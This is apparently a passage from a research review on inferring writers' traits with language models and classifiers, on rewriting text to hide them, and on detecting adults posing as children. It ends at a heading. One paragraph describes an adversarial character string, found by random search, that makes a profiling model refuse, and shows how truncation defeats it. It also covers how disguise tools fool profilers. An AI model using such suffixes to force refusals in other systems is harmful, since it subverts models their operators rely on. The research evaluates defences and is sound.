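|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight traits | 65.0% | 41.1% | 61.4% | 36.5% |
| Location | 59.3% | 10.2% | 56.1% | 16.3% |
| Occupation | 57.4% | 34.7% | 51.2% | 23.1% |
| Age | 50.0% | 37.9% | 48.2% | 32.9% |
| Gender | 89.0% | 78.7% | 85.6% | 74.8% |
| Income | 73.6% | 75.5% | 71.2% | 67.9% |
| Meaning preserved (score) | 100% | 78.7% | 93.7% | 83.3% |

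Masking hid most locations, since place names are easy to find and delete. It hid occupation less well, which a reader can infer from a description of a working day. It also left the text hard to read, with a readability score of 37%. On SynthPAI, where the comments avoid stating traits outright, masking lowered average accuracy only from 60.7% to 49.9%, while the loop lowered it to 33.4%.

Accuracy on gender and income barely changed under any method. Both have few possible values, so always guessing the most common one may give high accuracy. If three quarters of the writers were men, an accuracy of 74.8% would mean that the loop had removed all the evidence of gender. Shen and colleagues don't report the shares, so the table doesn't show how much of that evidence was left.

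Shen and colleagues' own tool first infers why the person is writing, then keeps the details that serve that purpose. On the Reddit-style texts, it hid traits better and preserved more meaning than the loop, with trait guesses 35.3% accurate and a meaning score of 95.6%. On SynthPAI, it preserved more meaning than the loop but hid traits less well, and trait guesses were still 41.0% accurate.

### Planting a wrong answer

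*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that picks a false value for a trait, such as 45 for a 30-year-old, and uses a model to edit the text to suggest that value, rather than only removing clues. After each edit, a second model predicts the trait, and the editing stops as soon as the prediction is wrong. This usually took one round.

On 525 artificial conversations, the profiler's accuracy across eight traits fell from 71.2% to 7.2%, compared with 43.2% with the guess-and-edit loop. On 196 real Reddit posts and comments in which people disclosed something about themselves, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 12.8%, compared with 40.8% with the loop.

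The 7.2% figure probably overstates how well the tool works. The profiler in these tests was Microsoft's Phi-3-small, and the best result came when Phi-3-small had also done the editing, so the tool could refine its edits against the same model used to test them. With three other models as editors, accuracy on the artificial conversations was between 13.5% and 15.4%, which is a better guide to how the tool would do against an unfamiliar profiler. For the real comments, Frikha and colleagues report only the version edited by Phi-3-small.

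A judge model scored the edited texts on meaning, readability and invented content. IncogniText got 92.2% on the artificial conversations and 87.5% on the real comments, compared with 98.8% and 98.0% for the loop. It lost points mainly because the judge counted the planted hints as invented content. Frikha and colleagues argue that the writer wants those changes. That is fair when the aim is to mislead strangers, but the hints will also mislead friends who read the post. A user who plants hints consistently is starting to build a false persona, which needs a different kind of test.

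### TRACE

TRACE, which Yan and colleagues published in 2026, refines the guess-and-edit loop by telling the editor more precisely what to change. It uses two sources of information:

- **Words.** A language model reads the post together with a question about the trait. Inside the model, attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the next step of the computation. TRACE takes the words with the highest weights just before the model answers, 10 for short texts and 30 for SynthPAI.
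- **Reasoning.** The model that guesses the trait also writes out its inference step by step, quoting the words that support each step.

The editor receives both and rewrites the passages that the inference depends on. The loop runs for at most five rounds. The table shows how often the profiler's first guess was correct when GPT-4o was the editor.

| Profiler and text | Original | Earlier loop | TRACE |
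|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, artificial comments | 71.2% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o, SynthPAI | 70.6% | 41.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o, real Reddit users | 78.6% | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, real Reddit users | 72.9% | 42.9% | 32.9% |

Yan and colleagues found the earlier loop slightly better than TRACE on the first set of comments. TRACE led by about eight answers on the roughly 70 labels from real users. The evidence that both methods cut accuracy by roughly half or more is much stronger than the evidence for ranking one above the other. The judge model's score for the edited text was 86.7% for TRACE and 88.3% for the earlier loop. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as editor, TRACE's score fell to 80.8%, while the earlier loop's was 91.7%.

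TRACE protected some traits better than others. Against a smaller profiler, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, it reduced accuracy on location from 73.6% to 6.9% but on income only from 51.3% to 41.3%. TRACE was also less protective when the profiler could make several guesses. With GPT-3.5 as the profiler, the first guess was right 26.9% of the time after TRACE, but one of its three guesses was right 56.4% of the time, partly because three guesses always cover both sexes.

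Yan and colleagues also tested a defence that leaves the post unchanged and adds a string of characters chosen to make the profiling model refuse to answer. A program tries random changes to the string until the model is likely to begin its reply with "I" and then "cannot" or "apologize". The defence cut the accuracy of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters from 53.7% to 1.7%. When the researchers removed between 8 and 64 characters from the end before asking the question, accuracy recovered to 27.4%. A profiler who removed the whole string would recover the original post, and a human reader would ignore the string.

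### What people manage on their own

Most people don't run their posts through such tools. In 2025 Wang and Feamster showed 240 Americans four SynthPAI comments each and asked which of eight traits a language model could infer from each comment. They then revealed the answer and asked the person to rewrite the comment to hide the trait.

Participants spotted the trait 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. They noticed location most often (67%) and occupation least often (21%). Their rewrites stopped the model's inference in 28% of cases, compared with 50% for ChatGPT when given a simple request and the same information. A tool that replaces detected personal information with placeholders stopped the inference in 24% of the comments where it found any.

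The 28% rate applies to people who knew which trait to hide. Someone posting normally would first have to notice that their post reveals a trait, so the rate without that help is probably lower. But participants were rewriting invented comments rather than their own, and may have tried less hard than they would to protect themselves.

Many participants changed the wording but left the clue. One turned "folks respected me driving them around more" into a sentence about giving people rides, and the model still inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. Another comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", which didn't hide Munich. A participant hid the city by changing the palace to a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch to a man, and dropping "ornate".

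Wang and Feamster classified 124 of the rewrites by strategy, and some used more than one:

| Strategy | Rewrites | Stopped the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 74 | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 41 | 63% |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 14 | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 58% |

These success rates are too high to apply to ordinary users, because the researchers picked about as many successful rewrites as failed ones. The strategies can still be usefully compared. Paraphrasing was the most popular and the least effective, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' result for automatic paraphrasing. The other four differed too little to rank reliably with so few examples.

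### Clues that other people supply

Users can edit their own tweets but not the ones other people send them. In *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*, Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky tested whether the public tweets a user receives reveal the user's traits. They found Twitter users who had stated a trait and had received at least 100 tweets, then trained one set of classifiers on the tweets these users wrote and another on the tweets they received.

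| Trait | Always giving the most common answer | User's own tweets | Tweets sent to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 52.0% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Religion | 63.2% | 71.5% | 74.4% |
| Diet | 51.3% | 55.7% | 62.6% |
| Extroversion | 64.8% | 65.3% | 67.3% |

Messages a user received were better evidence than the user's own tweets for all four traits other than age, though for extroversion neither source did much better than always guessing the most common answer. For age, the user's own tweets were better evidence, with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 4.1 years, compared with 5.4 years from the tweets they received and 6.2 years from always guessing the average age.

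People reveal each other's traits when they use words like "bro" or "you ladies", or wish each other a happy birthday. Tweets from about 20 correspondents were enough to achieve most of the accuracy. Correspondents who wrote often, or who followed the user and were followed back, gave better evidence of gender and age, but not of the other traits. Jurgens and colleagues suggest that this is because even casual contacts can see someone's gender and rough age, while religion and diet are less visible.

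The result probably overstates the risk for someone who hides a trait from everyone online. The users in this study had announced their traits publicly, so the people writing to them could know those traits. People who don't know a user's gender have less reason to call that user "bro". The method is most relevant to users who are careful in their own posts but whose friends know them offline.

Jurgens and colleagues also simulated users hiding a trait by adding correspondents whose messages suggest the opposite. If users knew which features the classifier used, adding 25% more correspondents brought its accuracy close to chance for gender, religion and extroversion. Users who only chose people that normally talk to the other gender needed about 80% more correspondents to hide their own gender. The simulation assumed that the new correspondents would talk to the user exactly as they talked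 to their existing friends, which is unlikely.

### Profilers that expect altered text

Frikha and colleagues and Yan and colleagues tested rewriting tools against profilers that did not account for the text having been edited. A profiler that suspects editing can do better. Zhai and colleagues measured the improvement in an authorship test with 15 bloggers and 100 posts from each. Their classifier named the right blogger for 76.7% of unaltered posts. This fell to 50.7% when a program simplified the sentences and to 44.3% when another program, Mutant-X, replaced words.

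The researchers then trained the classifier on altered posts. Accuracy on the altered test posts rose to 63.9% and 69.0% when the training posts came from both programs, and to 68.6% and 75.7% when they came only from the program used on the test posts. For Mutant-X, the second method recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the alteration.

Gröndahl and Asokan found the same with ParChoice. They used sentences by two bloggers, a teenage girl and an adult man, and tested how often a classifier recognised each writer. These are the results for the man:

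| | Sentences as written | Sentences altered by ParChoice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 94% | 52% |
| Classifier retrained on altered sentences | 88% | 92% |

Retraining undid the disguise but lowered performance on ordinary text by six points. It works because word replacement is systematic, so if the program always replaces a writer's favourite words with the same substitutes, the retrained model can use those substitutes as clues about the writer.

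When ParChoice picked its changes at random, retraining the classifier lowered its accuracy on the man's altered sentences from 89% to 38%. Gröndahl and Asokan see randomness as a partial answer to retraining. But random changes hid very little, so a profiler could keep using the ordinary classifier, which still labeled 89% of those sentences correctly.

Planted answers have a similar weakness. When a trait has only two options, as sex does in these datasets, knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. Frikha and colleagues report that IncogniText removed at least 90% of correct guesses for every trait except income. A profiler who knew that a text had been through the tool, and that the tool always plants the opposite sex, could reverse the answer and be right about nine times in ten. Reversal would also work wherever accuracy on a two-way choice is well below 50%, as in some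 of the ParChoice results. Planting a randomly chosen value, which is sometimes the true one, would prevent this.

Zhai and colleagues, and Gröndahl and Asokan, tested older software that mostly swapped words and left the facts in place. But if a language model has changed "the Residenz in Munich" to "a local spot", and nothing else in the post points to Munich, retraining cannot recover the city.

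### How to test fairly

Gröndahl and Asokan distinguish between a weak adversary, who trusts the classifier's answer, and a strong one, who knows the disguise technique and can train on its output. A fair test assumes the strong one. Good disguise tools are usually public, so a profiler can run them on other people's posts and learn what they do. A defence that works only while nobody knows about it will fail without warning, and users who relied on it can't take back what they have posted.

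For each trait, a tester needs the four kinds of figure shown in the table for the male blogger: those for an ordinary and an informed profiler, each on original and altered text. The informed profiler should be trained on altered posts by some users and tested on altered posts by others. At least one of the editing tools should be left out of its training, because a profiler may know that a text has been edited without knowing how. A language model can be informed by describing the tool in its instructions and including examples of the tool's edits.

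The profiler should also be a different model from the one inside the tool, and preferably a stronger one. IncogniText's figures show the difference this can make. The profiler should also have access to whatever a real one would, such as messages from the user's friends. *AgentDoxx* (2026) points out that existing tests of rewriting tools use language models on their own, so nobody knows how well the tools work against a profiler that can search the web. *LLMs as Linguistic Chameleons* (2026) adds a check in which an attacker tries to restore the hidden words from the surrounding text. This was easier when the rewriting kept more of the meaning, so the edits that are best for readers may be the easiest to undo.

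Scoring needs to account for refusals. Yan and colleagues' stricter measure counts a refusal as a random guess, so a refusal on a two-option question earns half a point. This raises the 1.7% for the added string to 14.1%. Each trait also needs a majority baseline.

Testing single posts is a poor way to measure how well a whole account hides its user's traits. Suppose rewriting leaves a usable clue to the user's town in only 5% of posts. If the posts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 contains a clue is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The tester should therefore alter each user's entire history and give all of it to the profiler.

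Even a careful version of this test would use posts that people wrote without trying to hide anything and that software later altered. Someone who has hidden their age for years may avoid whole subjects, and may also have revealed it once in an old post. Measuring accuracy on such users would require people who conceal a trait and are willing to tell a researcher what it is.

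## Testing against users who pretend to be someone else

Pretence is easier to study than concealment, because researchers can ask volunteers whose ages they know to write as someone else, then check what a profiler infers from the texts.

A false persona adds clues instead of removing them, so a profiler may give a confident answer that is wrong. The added clues come from the writer's idea of the other group, which is often a stereotype. Keeping up the act takes attention, so some of the writer's usual habits may remain. Here is an invented post by a 30-year-old who claims to be 65:

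> Forty years at the plant and my knees know it. Grandkids are over sunday so ill be doing the roast, wish me luck lol

| Words in the post | Kind of clue | Age it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Forty years at the plant" | False fact | About 60 or over |
| "my knees", "Grandkids" | Stereotype | About 60 or over |
| "sunday", "ill", "lol" | Habit the writer didn't think about | Perhaps under 40 |

A classifier that adds up a weight for each word would probably put this writer in the oldest group. The spelling is the only sign of the writer's real age, and it is weak evidence because some 65-year-olds spell this way too.

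Users who lie about who they are don't always change how they write. A 12-year-old who enters a false birth date to open an account may go on writing like a 12-year-old, and a profiler can then treat the text as it would an honest user's.

*Identity Deception Detection* (Pérez-Rosas, Davenport and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier study by Herring and Martinson of a game in which players posed as the other gender. The players wrote about stereotyped subjects, but their style still contained cues to their real gender, apparently without their knowing.

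*Detecting Deceptive Behaviour in the Wild* (Peersman, 2018) reviews experiments in which people imitated a particular writer's style, and the precision of authorship software fell from over 80% to under 5%. Software could still often detect the deception. One program correctly identified five of six deceptive documents and 22 of 28 honest ones, though six documents are too few to show how reliably it detects deception.

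### The Isis school experiment

Isis was a project at Lancaster University that built software for police who investigate crimes involving false personas, including adults who pose as children. Rashid, Baron and colleagues (2013), in *Who am I?*, explain that it estimates age and gender in four steps:

1. The program labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech.
2. It assigns each word or phrase to a field of meaning, such as finance, sport or government.
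3. It counts the words, parts of speech and fields of meaning.
4. It compares the counts with those from reference texts by each group, such as men and women. Separately, a classifier estimates the probability of each group from measures of style, such as punctuation, emoticons and variety of vocabulary. The program then combines the two results.

For age, the program first chooses between child (11 to 18) and adult, then between narrower bands. It also has an abstention threshold.

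Rashid and colleagues first tested the program on honest writers and speakers, 1,684 people in the British National Corpus, a collection of written and spoken English. They classified each person after training the program on all the others. They then tested it in two schools. Ost's *Balancing Autonomy Rights and Protection* describes the set-up at one of them. Pupils chatted for 15 minutes with someone in another room about a problem that this person supposedly had, such as a part-time job that left no time for revision, and then did the same with someone else. Half of the people in the other room were pupils of the same age, and half were adults posing as pupils.

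| Test | Threshold | Age: precision | Age: recall | Gender: precision | Gender: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, British National Corpus | 50% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| Honest, British National Corpus | 80% | 77.4% | 59.2% | 71.1% | 56.1% |
| School chats, half of them with posing adults | 50% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 80.6% | 77.1% |
| School chats, half of them with posing adults | 80% | 93.2% | 58.6% | 84.1% | 52.9% |

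The school percentages are all consistent with a sample of 70 cases. At the 50% threshold, the program got 59 of 70 ages right. At 80%, it gave 44 answers and got 41 right, so the higher threshold removed eight wrong answers but also 18 right ones.

Rashid and colleagues conclude that their analysis works better when people are deceptive. Its scores are higher in the schools than on the corpus, but the tests differ in other ways that could explain the rise. The corpus contains adults of 19 and 20, who are hard to tell from 18-year-olds. May-Chahal reports in *Can you spot a stranger on the net?* that the adults in the schools were teachers, so few of them can have been close to the dividing age. On Netlog, with no deception involved, leaving out the users nearest the dividing age raised accuracy by 17 points, more than the 12-point rise here. The corpus also mixes books and conversation,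 while the school texts were all short chats about set problems. Rashid and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,684 people were children, so readers can't compare the 72% accuracy with that of always answering "adult".

The school test was small, with 59 correct answers out of 70, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 91%. That range assumes 70 different writers. There were probably ten people in each of the seven school years from 11 to 18. The pupils had to match the age of the class, so they must have changed from session to session, but the same five adults could have taken part in all of them, in which case the result for adults would come from only five people. And if the researchers left out one chat at a time when testing, rather than one person, the program could have learned those adults' habits from their other chats.

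The university's press release, *Software developers tackle child grooming on the net* (2010), reports a better earlier result of 47 correct out of 50. If the later 70 cases include those 50, the program got only 12 of the other 20 right.

### Why the children scored 18%

Rashid and colleagues contrast the program's 84.29% with the pupils' own judgement, reporting that only 18% of pupils could tell whether they were chatting with an adult or a child. Ost explains that pupils who were talking to an adult posing as a child recognised the adult 18% of the time. The figure can't be an ordinary accuracy score, because guessing would be right half the time. According to the press release, about four in five pupils thought they were chatting to a teenager when it was an adult, which matches Ost's explanation.

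The 18% is a recall figure for adults only, whereas the program's 84.29% covers adults and children together. A pupil who always answered "child" would recognise no adults and still be right in half of all cases. If the pupils recognised 90% of the real children, their overall accuracy would have been about 54%. The fair comparison is with the program's score on the same adults, which Ost puts at 94%, though the press release seems to describe that figure as covering children and adults together. On either reading, the program did far better than the pupils.

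The figures for gender are harder to reconcile. Rashid and colleagues report that pupils identified the other person's gender correctly in 58.8% of cases. May-Chahal, who worked on the same project, reports that only 10% of 260 guesses were correct. Random guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so these pupils must have been misled, and May-Chahal may have counted only the cases in which someone posed as the other gender. Her figure for age, 16% of 743 guesses, could also be the share of false personas that pupils saw through.

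The pupils mostly judged by subject matter, slang and whether the person claimed to be a child, all of which an impostor can choose. Those who suspected an adult pointed more often to how the person chatted than to the subject. Many of the pupils had already had internet safety lessons, according to Tes' *Textspeak lulls students into false sense of security*.

### Adults in a Flemish chat room

Peersman ran a similar experiment in Flanders with 24 adults and 24 adolescents aged 12 to 14. Each adult pretended to be between 12 and 15 in a 20-minute live chat with an adolescent. Fourteen of the adults were teachers or youth educators, two were police officers and one was a psychologist. Peersman chose them because they knew young people's culture or had training in questioning people, which makes the test harder. Each wrote about 145 words and symbols. Afterwards, every adolescent guessed that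 the other person was under 16.

The two classifiers were trained on data from honest Netlog users under 16 and over 20. As in the AMoC study, one used joined posts and the other pooled its predictions.

| Method | Honest Netlog users (F1 for adults) | Posing adults labelled adult | Real adolescents labelled adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined posts | 88.8% | 14 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Pooled predictions | 89.8% | 24 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

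The two methods did almost equally well on honest users, but the joined method failed in the chat room. It gave the label "adult" to nearly as many real adolescents as adults posing as adolescents, so it barely separated the two groups. The real adolescents weren't pretending, so the mistakes about them probably come from the change of genre, from social network posts to a live chat with a stranger. That change may also account for some of the mistakes about adults.

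The pooled method caught every adult, including both police officers, though two officers are too few to show whether training helps someone assume an identity. The method labelled only 236 of the adults' 706 messages, about a third, as adult, but the model that combined these predictions still labelled all 24 writers correctly. This fits the idea that people slip now and then. The evidence would be stronger if Peersman had also reported the share of the real adolescents' messages that looked adult, because a third may be normal for a 13-year-old in a chat room.

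The perfect score is also partly due to the method answering "adult" so often. It did so for 33 of the 48 people, including 9 of the 24 children. On a platform, most accounts that claim to belong to children do belong to children. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 such accounts belong to adults. At the rates in this experiment, the method would flag all 100 but also about 3,700 of the 9,900 children, so only about one in 38 flagged accounts would belong to an adult. Because the experiment included only 24 adults, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

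### Writing as an 18-year-old or a 65-year-old

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues collected 604 surveys from paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. Each worker described themselves and wrote about a topic of their choice, then did both again while pretending to be a man or woman aged 18 or 65. The workers were 33 to 35 years old on average. Every answer had to have at least 400 characters, so the two answers for each persona total roughly 150 words or more, compared with about 12 for a typical Netlog post.

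The researchers tested whether a classifier could identify the writer's real gender, and whether the writer was over 30, from the text written in the persona. The table shows the results with single words and word pairs as features.

| Persona | Real trait to predict | Always naming the larger group | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Gender | 60% | 82.7% |
| Man | Gender | 61% | 87.0% |
| Aged 18 | Over 30 or not | 55% | 86.2% |
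| Aged 65 | Over 30 or not | 58% | 83.8% |

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues also report scores for all the personas together, 86.2% for gender and 83.4% for age. For these scores, the classifier may have predicted the persona's traits instead of the writer's, which is much easier because the writers announced the persona's traits. The paper gives baselines of 50% and 51%, which match the mix of personas, half of them male and about half aged 18. Always guessing the larger group of writers would have scored higher, since 61% were women and 57% were over 30. The scores in the table don't have this problem, since each row covers a single gender or age of persona.

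Scores of 83% to 87% are high for people who are pretending, given that PAN's 2018 winner reached 82.2% on gender with honest Twitter users. The two results are only loosely comparable, because people mention their families, jobs and hobbies far more when describing themselves than when tweeting. Many of the writers also shared their persona's gender, so they had only their age to disguise.

In another test, a classifier distinguished texts people wrote as themselves from texts they wrote in a persona, with 86.7% accuracy against a baseline of 50.1%. Much of this may have been easy, because every persona was 18 or 65 and most of the writers were neither. Words like "freshman" and "retired" would reveal the persona however well or badly the writer imitated someone of that age. These words wouldn't reliably identify personas on a real platform, where many people who say they are 18 are telling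 the truth.

People writing as someone else draw on stereotypes in their choice of words. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues compared texts written in a persona with truthful ones, using a dictionary that sorts words into categories. Internet slang was about five times as prominent when older people wrote as 18-year-olds, and swearing about four times as prominent. Women who wrote as men used more swear words and filler words, a stereotype that didn't match the men in the study, whose own texts were marked by words about achievement, money and work.

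Pérez-Rosas and colleagues conclude that women posing as men are easier to identify than men posing as women. The difference is only four points, with about 300 texts on each side, and could easily be chance. They also infer from similar word counts that women are good at imitating men, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that these women are easier to identify. The real men's texts, the women's texts as men and the men's texts as women were all nearly identical on that measure (correlations of at least 0.99), so it can't show who imitates well.

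The workers had little reason to be convincing. They were paid for a coherent answer of the right length, and nobody replied, asked questions or became suspicious. A fraudster who loses money when a victim doubts the story has more practice and takes more care, so scores on such people could be lower. On the other hand, a fraudster has to keep up a persona through weeks of real conversation, while these workers had to invent only two answers.

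### Does pretending make a writer easier to spot?

Two of the studies suggest that pretending makes users easier to profile. One is by Rashid and colleagues, who claim this for the Isis software. In the other, *Machine learning to detect online grooming*, a program first sorts people in chat logs into adults and children, then checks each apparent child for signs of pretence. According to its summary, ordinary adults were hard to tell from children, but adults posing as children could be told from real children with high accuracy. By contrast, the F1 of Peersman's joined method for adults fell from 88.8% on honest users to 55.0% on the volunteers.

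Training may be part of the explanation. Peersman's classifiers were trained only on honest users, so they could recognise an adult only where the adult's usual style came through. A program trained on examples of pretence can also learn its signs, such as an excess of slang, just as retrained classifiers learned to classify texts despite ParChoice's changes. But a program trained to spot teachers in a school experiment may not recognise an offender with years of practice, and it may flag a real teenager who uses a lot of slang.

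To measure the effect of pretence, a researcher would run the same profiler on texts that the same people wrote in the same setting, both as themselves and in a persona. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues collected such texts but report gender and age predictions only for those written in a persona. Gröndahl and Asokan add that the useful features probably vary with the trait, so a result about age may have little bearing on a false occupation.

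All of these experiments also tested adults, and none included children claiming to be adults. Platforms have to deal with both adults and children who pretend to be someone else.

### Texts by real offenders

Volunteers may write differently from people who want something from a victim, so some researchers use real cases. PAN's *Author Profiling 2013* (2013) announced that the competition's data would include documents by authors who pretend to be minors, such as chat lines by sexual predators. Rosso and Rangel, two of the organisers, say they added a small number of these, along with sexual chats between adults, hoping to expose predators' fake profiles. They report that most of the 21 teams identified the predators' age and gender correctly.

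This result looks impressive beside the overall results, but it does not necessarily show that the programs could detect pretence. The correct age group was an adult one for both the predators and the adults in the sexual chats, so a program that treated sexual content as a sign of adulthood would have been right about both. Overall, the best team got both age group and gender right for only 38.9% of the English authors, against a baseline of 16.5%. A harder test would include sexual talk among teenagers, which researchers have good reason not to collect or publish.

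Not every predator pretends to be young. Peersman used closed court files to obtain the chats of 13 men convicted in Belgium, and only five of them had posed as an adolescent in at least one conversation. The pooled method labelled all 13 as adults. This is partly because it labels people as adults too readily, as it did with 9 of the 24 real adolescents. Still, if the five men had been no more likely than those adolescents to be labelled as adults, the method would have labelled all five that way less than 1% of the time. It is less clear what gave them away, because a classifier may treat sexual messages as adult whoever writes them.

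The main public source of such chats in English is a website whose adult volunteers posed as children and waited for offenders to contact them. Peersman points out that the volunteers couldn't go along with requests for pictures as a real child might, which may have changed how the offenders wrote.

In *How linguistics can help us catch sex offenders* (Oxford University Press), a linguist describes a man in his early twenties who used 17 personas between 2009 and 2011, including a teenage boy, a young woman and a modelling agent. She sorted his messages by purpose, such as building rapport, steering the conversation towards sex or applying pressure. She had expected the personas to behave differently depending on their age, gender or ethnicity, but sixteen of them behaved as sexual pursuers. The other acted more like a friend or boyfriend. News reports and police records confirmed much of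 what that persona had told people about himself, so it was probably close to the real man.

The method compares personas that the police already know belong to one person, and doesn't infer age or gender. The persona that stands out may be the most truthful. It was in this case, but a single case can't show how often this happens, and another offender might use his most elaborate invention with the victims he likes most. The linguist suggests that such analysis could also help undercover officers sound like members of an offenders' group. Testing this would require a separate experiment in which officers assume an identity before and after training, and people who know the group judge the results.

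### Counting false profiles on an adult site

In *Fake it till you make it*, Magdy, Elkhatib and colleagues tried to find pretenders among existing users of PornHub, a pornography site with profiles, friends and comments, rather than recruit them. They collected 99,727 profiles, of which the site's staff had verified 5,484 by checking a photograph of the user with a message linking them to the account. They trained models on the 1,231 verified users with at least ten comments, applied them to 11,182 unverified users, and labelled people as likely liars when the predicted age or gender disagreed with the profile. They flagged 38% of the unverified users for age and 25% for gender.

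The 38% is probably not evidence of lying, because the method would flag close to that share of users even if everyone told the truth. Magdy and colleagues flagged a user when the predicted age differed from the claimed one by more than 5.581 years, the model's average error on verified users, whose ages they took as true. Many honest users must therefore exceed that threshold. About 42% would if the errors follow a normal distribution, and about 37% would if the distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails.

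The 25% figure for gender is harder to dismiss as model error. The model was right about 92.0% of the verified users, compared with about 73% for always answering "male". If the unverified users were similar and all honest, it would wrongly flag only about 8% of them. The difference could come from lying, or from unverified users who differ from the verified ones the model learned from. The model mistook 23% of verified women for men but only about 2% of verified men for women, so it would wrongly flag honest women far more often than honest men. The paper also reports that the model flagged 35.1% of male accounts and 60.7% of female ones, which is inconsistent with an overall rate of 25% because both rates are higher.

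Most of the model's success on gender came from information other than the comments, such as the number and gender of a user's friends. Profiles that claimed to be female had 396 friends on average, compared with 185 for those that claimed to be male. A man who passes as a woman will attract friends as a woman does, which will make the model more likely to classify him as female, so it would tend to miss the most convincing personas.

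The model's use of friend counts to decide who was lying also undermines a finding about motives. Magdy and colleagues report that men posing as women had more friends (314) than honest men (195) but fewer than honest women (444). The model was more likely to mistake an honest woman for a man posing as one if she had few friends. The researchers call their results flags for further checks and say that surveys would have to confirm them.

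### Personas written by language models

In all of these tests, a person wrote the persona's text, so some of that person's writing habits could show in it. When a language model writes the text, the habits are mostly the model's. Clues to the person's real traits would then have to come from the instructions and facts they give the model, and perhaps from messages they write themselves.

SynthPAI's artificial comments suggest how a profiler would treat users who pretend to be someone else. GPT-4o correctly inferred 70.6% of the invented traits, but these answers count as correct only because the profiles don't describe real people. If a 40-year-old had used the same method to write as a 25-year-old, the answer "25" would be wrong about the person, even if it matched the text.

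A search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured how often a profiler recovers a person's real traits when a language model writes their persona. The nearest ones measure how convincing the persona is. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes IMPersona, an experiment in which models learned to impersonate particular people from their text messages and then chatted with people who knew them. Some topics, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, needed only the right style, while others, such as a song that puts the person in a good mood, needed personal knowledge. The experiment measured how often the models fooled these acquaintances, but a model can fail to fool them and still hide its user's age.

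*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) had people judge answers that models gave as supporters of a political party, as men or women, or as members of a religion. In the political roles, raters fully accepted 87–90% of human answers but at most 75% of any model's. There were also gaps in the gender and religious roles. An unconvincing persona might make a reader suspicious, but it wouldn't reveal who is behind it.

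None of the tests with human pretenders used a large language model as the profiler. Such a model relies heavily on stated facts and subject matter, the parts of a persona that a writer controls most easily, so it might be easier to fool than a classifier that counts function words. But it can also detect contradictions that a word-counting program would miss, such as a supposed 18-year-old remembering watching the 1969 moon landing. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues made their texts public, so anyone could run the comparison, though a language model's training data may include the texts, which were published in 2017.

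## Using a profile in a criminal investigation

An estimate of a writer's age or home town can help police decide which chat logs to read first or where to look for an unknown writer, or it can serve as evidence against a named person. An estimate that is good enough for one of these purposes may be useless for another, because mistakes have different consequences in each.

| Use | What police start with | What a mistake costs | What the use demands |
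|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a backlog | Files that officers will read anyway | Delay | A better order than chance |
| Producing a lead | A text by an unknown writer | Wasted work, or a guilty person ruled out | Specific clues that officers can check in another way |
| Giving evidence | A named defendant | A wrongful conviction or acquittal | Known error rates on similar texts, and a stated weight |

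### Sorting a backlog

In 2013 Rashid and colleagues wrote that backlogs of six to nine months were common in the analysis of online communications. Commercial tools extracted messages from hard disks and phones, but officers had to read them with little help beyond keyword searches.

Suppose police have a backlog of 1,000 chat logs from users who claim to be children, and 50 of the logs are from adults. If a detector misclassifies 15.7% of each group, the overall error rate for age in the Isis school test, it will flag 42 of the 50 adults and 149 of the 950 children. Officers who start with these 191 logs will find 42 adults, compared with about ten in 191 logs picked at random. The detector saves a lot of time, even though more than three quarters of the logs it flags are from children.

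This works only if officers read the other 809 logs later. If they close those files unread, they miss eight adults and are in effect using the software to decide who is innocent.

### When offenders are rare

Now suppose a platform runs the same detector on 100,000 accounts that claim to belong to children, and only 100 belong to adults. The detector flags 84 of the adults, but also 15.7% of the 99,900 children, or about 15,700. Only about one flag in 187 is correct. Spending 20 minutes on each flagged account would take more than 5,000 hours.

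The detector is as accurate as before, but adults are much rarer among these accounts. The table shows its expected results for 100,000 accounts at different base rates.

| Accounts that belong to adults | Adults flagged | Children flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 84 | 15,684 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 843 | 15,543 | 5.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 8,430 | 14,130 | 37.4% |
| 1 in 2 | 42,150 | 7,850 | 84.3% |

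The last row matches the school test, where half of the hidden chat partners were adults. A platform can't choose its base rate, but adults will probably make up a larger share of the accounts it checks if, for example, it runs the detector only on accounts that other users have reported.

A second check also helps. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would confirm 71 of the 84 flagged adults and 2,462 of the 15,684 flagged children, so one confirmed flag in 36 would be right. A third such detector would bring this to about one in seven. When offenders are rare, a low error rate on innocent people matters most. A second detector that recognised the same share of adults but wrongly confirmed only one child in 100 would leave 71 adults and 157 children, so nearly a third of the flags would be right after two steps.

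Two programs that learned from similar texts will make correlated mistakes. For example, both may take a child who writes formally for an adult. If the second program repeats every mistake of the first, still only one flag in 187 is right. A different kind of evidence, such as the name on a payment card, is a more independent check where the law allows police to obtain it.

### Producing a lead

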